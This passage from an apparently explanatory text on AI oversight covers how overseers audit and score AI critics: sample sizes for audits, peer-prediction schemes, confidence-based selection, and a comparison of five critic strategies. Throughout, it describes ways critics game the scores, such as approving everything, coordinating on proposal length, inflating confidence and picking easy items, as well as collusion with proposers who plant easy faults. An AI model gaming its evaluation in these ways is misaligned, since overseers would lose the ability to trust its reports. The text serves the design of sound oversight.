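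The overseer can audit some items more often than others, as long as every item has some chance of being audited and the overseer records that chance. Auditing half of the honest critic's flags and 5% of its approvals takes about 102 audits. Each audited flag then gets a weight of 2, and each audited approval gets a weight of 20. The typical error in the number of correct flags is about 8, compared with 25 if the overseer audits 10% of everything. But the typical error in the number of misses rises from 16 to 24, so the best division depends on which mistakes worry the overseer more.

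### How many audited flags are enough?

If an overseer audits n flags and a share p of them prove correct, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

When a critic's measured precision is 61% over 50 audited flags, the margin of error is 13.5 percentage points, so its true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 75%. Halving that margin takes four times as many audits.

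Small records are especially misleading when an overseer picks the best of many critics. Suppose 20 critics all have a true precision of 61%, and the overseer audits 50 flags from each. Purely by luck, the best will typically appear to have a precision of about 74% and the worst about 48%.

Comparing two critics takes more data than most overseers will have. The overseer needs about 94 audited flags from each critic to detect a 20-point gap in precision, about 380 for a 10-point gap, and about 1,500 for a 5-point gap. These figures assume an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of finding one where none exists. The honest critic raises 115 flags per 1,000 proposals, so collecting 380 audited flags takes about 3,300 proposals even if the overseer audits every flag, and about 66,000 at a 5% audit rate.

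These numbers hold only if each audited flag is a separate piece of evidence. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI model tried to find planted flaws in medical prediction models by querying them. It succeeded in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. If the runs had been independent, the estimated range for its true success rate would be 88% to 99%. But the AI model was run three times on each of 24 flawed models, and the three results always agreed, so the runs counted as only 24 independent results and the range was 80% to 99%. Ten flags about one shared component likewise give little more evidence of a critic's skill than one flag does.

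### Peer prediction

Some claims take too much work to audit, or nobody can settle them for years. For such claims, peer prediction can score a critic's report by comparing it with other critics' reports on the same item. Critics that look carefully at the same proposal tend to see the same faults, so agreement is some evidence of care.

The simplest version gives two critics a point whenever their verdicts match, which rewards them for approving everything. In the running example, two honest critics with independent errors agree on 87% of proposals, while two critics that approve everything agree on all of them. Even when its partner is honest, a critic scores higher by approving everything than by judging honestly, because the partner approves 88.5% of proposals.

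A better version subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which the overseer estimates by comparing the two critics' verdicts on different proposals. Honest critics would match 87.3% of the time on the same proposal and 79.6% of the time on different ones, so each earns 0.873 − 0.796, or about 0.08 points per proposal. Two critics that approve everything always match, whether the proposals are the same or different, so they earn nothing.

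Critics can game the better version if both flag every proposal that is longer than average, which is half of them. They then always agree on the same proposal and agree half the time on different ones, so each earns 0.5 points, more than six times what honest review earns. They don't have to read the proposals or communicate with each other, and training on the score could teach both the same shortcut.

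Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that peer-prediction schemes always have uninformative equilibria, in which nobody gains by being the only one to do the work. They also proved that if all reviewers can observe the same feature with little effort, no scheme that relies only on their reports, and doesn't need to know in advance how those reports are distributed, can guarantee that honest review earns the highest reward. Some experiments with people found honest reporting, but in one the participants coordinated on worthless reports.

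Gao and colleagues then compared two ways of using a limited number of trusted checks. One pays for agreement with peers on the items that nobody checks. The other pays a fixed amount on those items. Under the fixed payment, careful work is worthwhile when

chance of a check × extra reward for careful work when checked ≥ cost of the work

If careful work takes 1 unit of effort and earns 10 units more than guessing when somebody checks it, a 10% chance of a check is enough to offset that effort. The scheme that also rewards agreement needs at least as many checks, because an honest reviewer loses the agreement reward when everyone else reports the easily judged feature, and the checks have to make up for that loss too.

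*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that the proof covers only peer-prediction schemes that are worthless to begin with, so it is unsurprising that they don't help. But it accepts that the result could be a strong criticism wherever critics can all observe the same features with little effort. AI review nearly always has such features, including length, formatting and the proposer's name. An overseer with the resources to audit should therefore put its effort into audits first.

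Peer prediction also depends on reviewers making independent mistakes. *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) describes a scheme for sites like Wikipedia in which a random committee decides whether a contribution breaks the rules. Rewarding committees for finding violations would lead members to report one every time, so a member who reports a violation and is outvoted loses a token. If each member is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a committee of ten will wrongly accept a bad contribution less than 0.05% of the time. If all ten run on the same AI model and make the same mistakes, they will wrongly accept it 10% of the time. It also remains an equilibrium for every member to always report "acceptable", or always "unacceptable". Alechina and colleagues expect members to monitor honestly because most of them want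 the rules enforced, but an overseer can't assume that critics trained on a score want this.

The method has had some success with language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) scored each model's answer by how much it helped a small "expert" model predict another model's answer. They tested the score on an 8-billion-parameter model that had lost accuracy after training on deceptive answers. Training on the score restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and nobody supplied correct answers. The scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02).

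The tests also showed that the score's effect depends on the other reviewers. It favoured honesty when one of the four models was deceptive, but favoured deception when two or three were. A smaller expert model did better with two deceptive models but gave mixed results with three. The proofs cover only a single model that deceives while the others are honest, so they give no guarantee against collusion.

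### When confidence decides who gets the work

An overseer who has time to investigate only two objections may choose the two that critics state most confidently, so critics compete for those two places. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of competition. A proper score alone doesn't keep critics honest here, because slightly exaggerating their confidence can determine whether their objection is investigated at all.

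Suppose a critic believes that its objection has a 50% chance of being right, and the least confident objection that the overseer would still investigate stands at 60%. By claiming 61%, the critic wins the overseer's attention. If the Brier score has a weight of η, exaggerating by d costs ηd² on average, which is only 0.012 when η is 1. Exaggeration pays whenever the benefit b of being chosen satisfies

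b > ηd²

Raising η doesn't solve this, because a critic just below the cutoff needs only a tiny exaggeration.

Audited pivot scoring changes the payment in four steps:

1. Subtract the benefit of being chosen, so that winning is worth nothing by itself.
2. Charge the critic for what the others lose by its being chosen, judged by their own reports.
3. If an audit takes place, credit the critic with the value of its work if it was right, divided by the chance of an audit.
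4. In the same audit, add a proper score for the stated probability, also divided by the chance of an audit.

Suppose there is one place, a correct objection is worth 1 unit, and the rival reports a 60% chance of being correct. A critic that believes its own chance is 50% but reports 61% wins the place, expects a credit of 0.5 and is charged 0.6. It therefore expects to lose 0.1, plus another 0.012 on the proper score. A critic that believes its chance is 80% expects to gain 0.2 by winning. Zhou and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the honest report is always the single best report.

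In one paper's main experiment, six agents built on Qwen and DeepSeek models competed for two places on each of 200 web-search queries. Agents rewarded only for being chosen raised their stated confidence by an average of 22 percentage points compared with agents simply asked to restate it. Of the agents that would have missed the cutoff by reporting honestly, 95.8% claimed enough confidence to cross it. Adding a Brier score reduced the average rise to 7 points, but 51.6% of such agents still crossed the cutoff.

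In another test, agents also had a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report. With only the Brier score added, 75.3% crossed the cutoff, compared with 0.8% under audited pivot scoring. A simpler rule subtracts the benefit of being chosen and adds a proper score, but omits the charge and the credit for value. Under that rule, 2.1% crossed the cutoff. The simpler rule also chose exactly the agents that honest reports would have chosen in 92.5% of queries, compared with 85.5% for audited pivot scoring. Most of the improvement therefore comes from cancelling the benefit of being chosen.

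The extra steps in audited pivot scoring help when agents calculate their payoffs imperfectly. In simulations with random errors in these calculations, the simpler rule made the wrong choice in 18.6% of cases and audited pivot scoring in 11.2%. Both rules do worse when the overseer misjudges what being chosen is worth. With an error of 5%, audited pivot scoring chose exactly the right agents in 46.5% of cases, compared with about 15% for the simpler rule.

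Audits are the main burden. At a 10% audit rate, payments varied 15 times as much as with full audits on the web queries and 30 times as much in a second test on database faults. In more than half the rounds, no agent was audited. The proof assumes that agents care only about the current round and don't collude, and that the overseer knows every benefit they get from being chosen. The last assumption fails if a critic wants a particular rival's plan stopped, because the overseer can't subtract that benefit.

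### Five critics under five scores

The running example shows how audits change the ranking of critics that use different strategies. Each critic is responsible for all 1,000 proposals. As before, a caught fault saves 10 units and investigating a flag uses 1. The overseer treats any forecast above 50% as a flag.

The honest critic assigns a 61% chance of a fault to each of the 115 proposals it flags and 3.4% to each of the rest. The critic that flags everything assigns 100% to every proposal, the silent one 0%, and the base-rate critic 10%. The critic that picks easy items assesses only 420 proposals, 20 with obvious faults and 400 that are obviously sound, and gets them all right with complete confidence. Its first four scores cover only those 420.

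Audited net value is the savings from caught faults minus the cost of flags. It is the average estimate that random audits across all 1,000 proposals would give if auditors made no mistakes. A skipped proposal counts as approved.

| Critic | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | Brier score (lower is better) | Audited net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 92.5% | 70% | 0.65 | 0.056 | 585 |
| Flags everything | 10% | 100% | 0.18 | 0.900 | 0 |
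| Stays silent | 90% | 0% | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Reports the base rate | 90% | 0% | 0 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Picks easy items | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.000 | 180 |

The critic that picks easy items gets perfect marks on the first four scores, even though it is worth less than a third as much as the honest critic. Most of its advantage disappears once the overseer counts the skipped proposals as approvals with a 10% chance of a fault. Its recall falls to 20%, its F1 falls to 0.33 and its Brier score worsens to 0.070, but its accuracy is still 92%, almost the same as the honest critic's.

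The last column depends on the weights given to different errors, because flagging everything becomes the better strategy once missed faults count heavily enough. The ranking also depends on having enough audits. Suppose the honest critic also catches the 20 glaring faults, and so is worth 405 units more than the critic that picks easy items. If the overseer audits 5% of 1,000 proposals, the typical error in the estimate of that difference is about 280. Over 10,000 proposals, the difference grows to 4,050 and the error to only about 880, so the overseer can be confident which critic is better.

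Net value should be reported alongside a proper score, because it treats forecasts of 51% and 99% alike. It also ignores when the critic objected, and a proposer can inflate it by planting easy faults for its partner to find. If each of the 100 obvious mistakes in the earlier example would really have caused a loss of 10 units, the critic's audited net value would rise from 585 to 1,490, but its recall on flaws planted by the overseer would stay the same. When a critic's net value jumps while its recall on those flaws stays flat, both the critic and the proposer deserve a closer look.

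### Where the combined tools still fail

Audits cannot reveal faults that the auditor also misses. If auditors overlook 15 of the honest critic's 30 misses, the critic will appear to have caught 70 of 85 faults, a recall of 82% instead of the true 70%. More audits make this estimate more precise but don't correct it. Any of the systems that Litvak tested would have been useless as an auditor for the seven omissions. An overseer can reduce shared misses by using auditors that work differently from the critic, such as human specialists, physical tests or ordinary software. In the study of medical prediction models, a conventional script found all 24 planted flaws, including the one that the AI model missed in every run, although the script needed a list of established risk factors.

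Planted flaws have a related limit, because the overseer can plant only the kinds of flaw it has thought of. It can improve the selection by copying real flaws that were found after a critic had approved the work, but this still leaves out kinds that nobody has discovered yet.

Rare, grave faults are the hardest to measure. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 has a fault that would destroy a factory. About ten in 10,000 proposals would have such a fault, and a 5% audit would have only a 40% chance of including even one of them. To have a 95% chance, the overseer would have to audit about 26% of the proposals. Even if 300 audited approvals contain no grave fault, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean audits.

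The overseer can audit a much larger share of high-stakes proposals, perhaps all of them, and use the weights to keep the overall estimates unbiased. This works when the stakes are visible in advance, as with a chemical plant. A proposal that looks routine but contains a grave fault would still have only a 5% chance of being audited.
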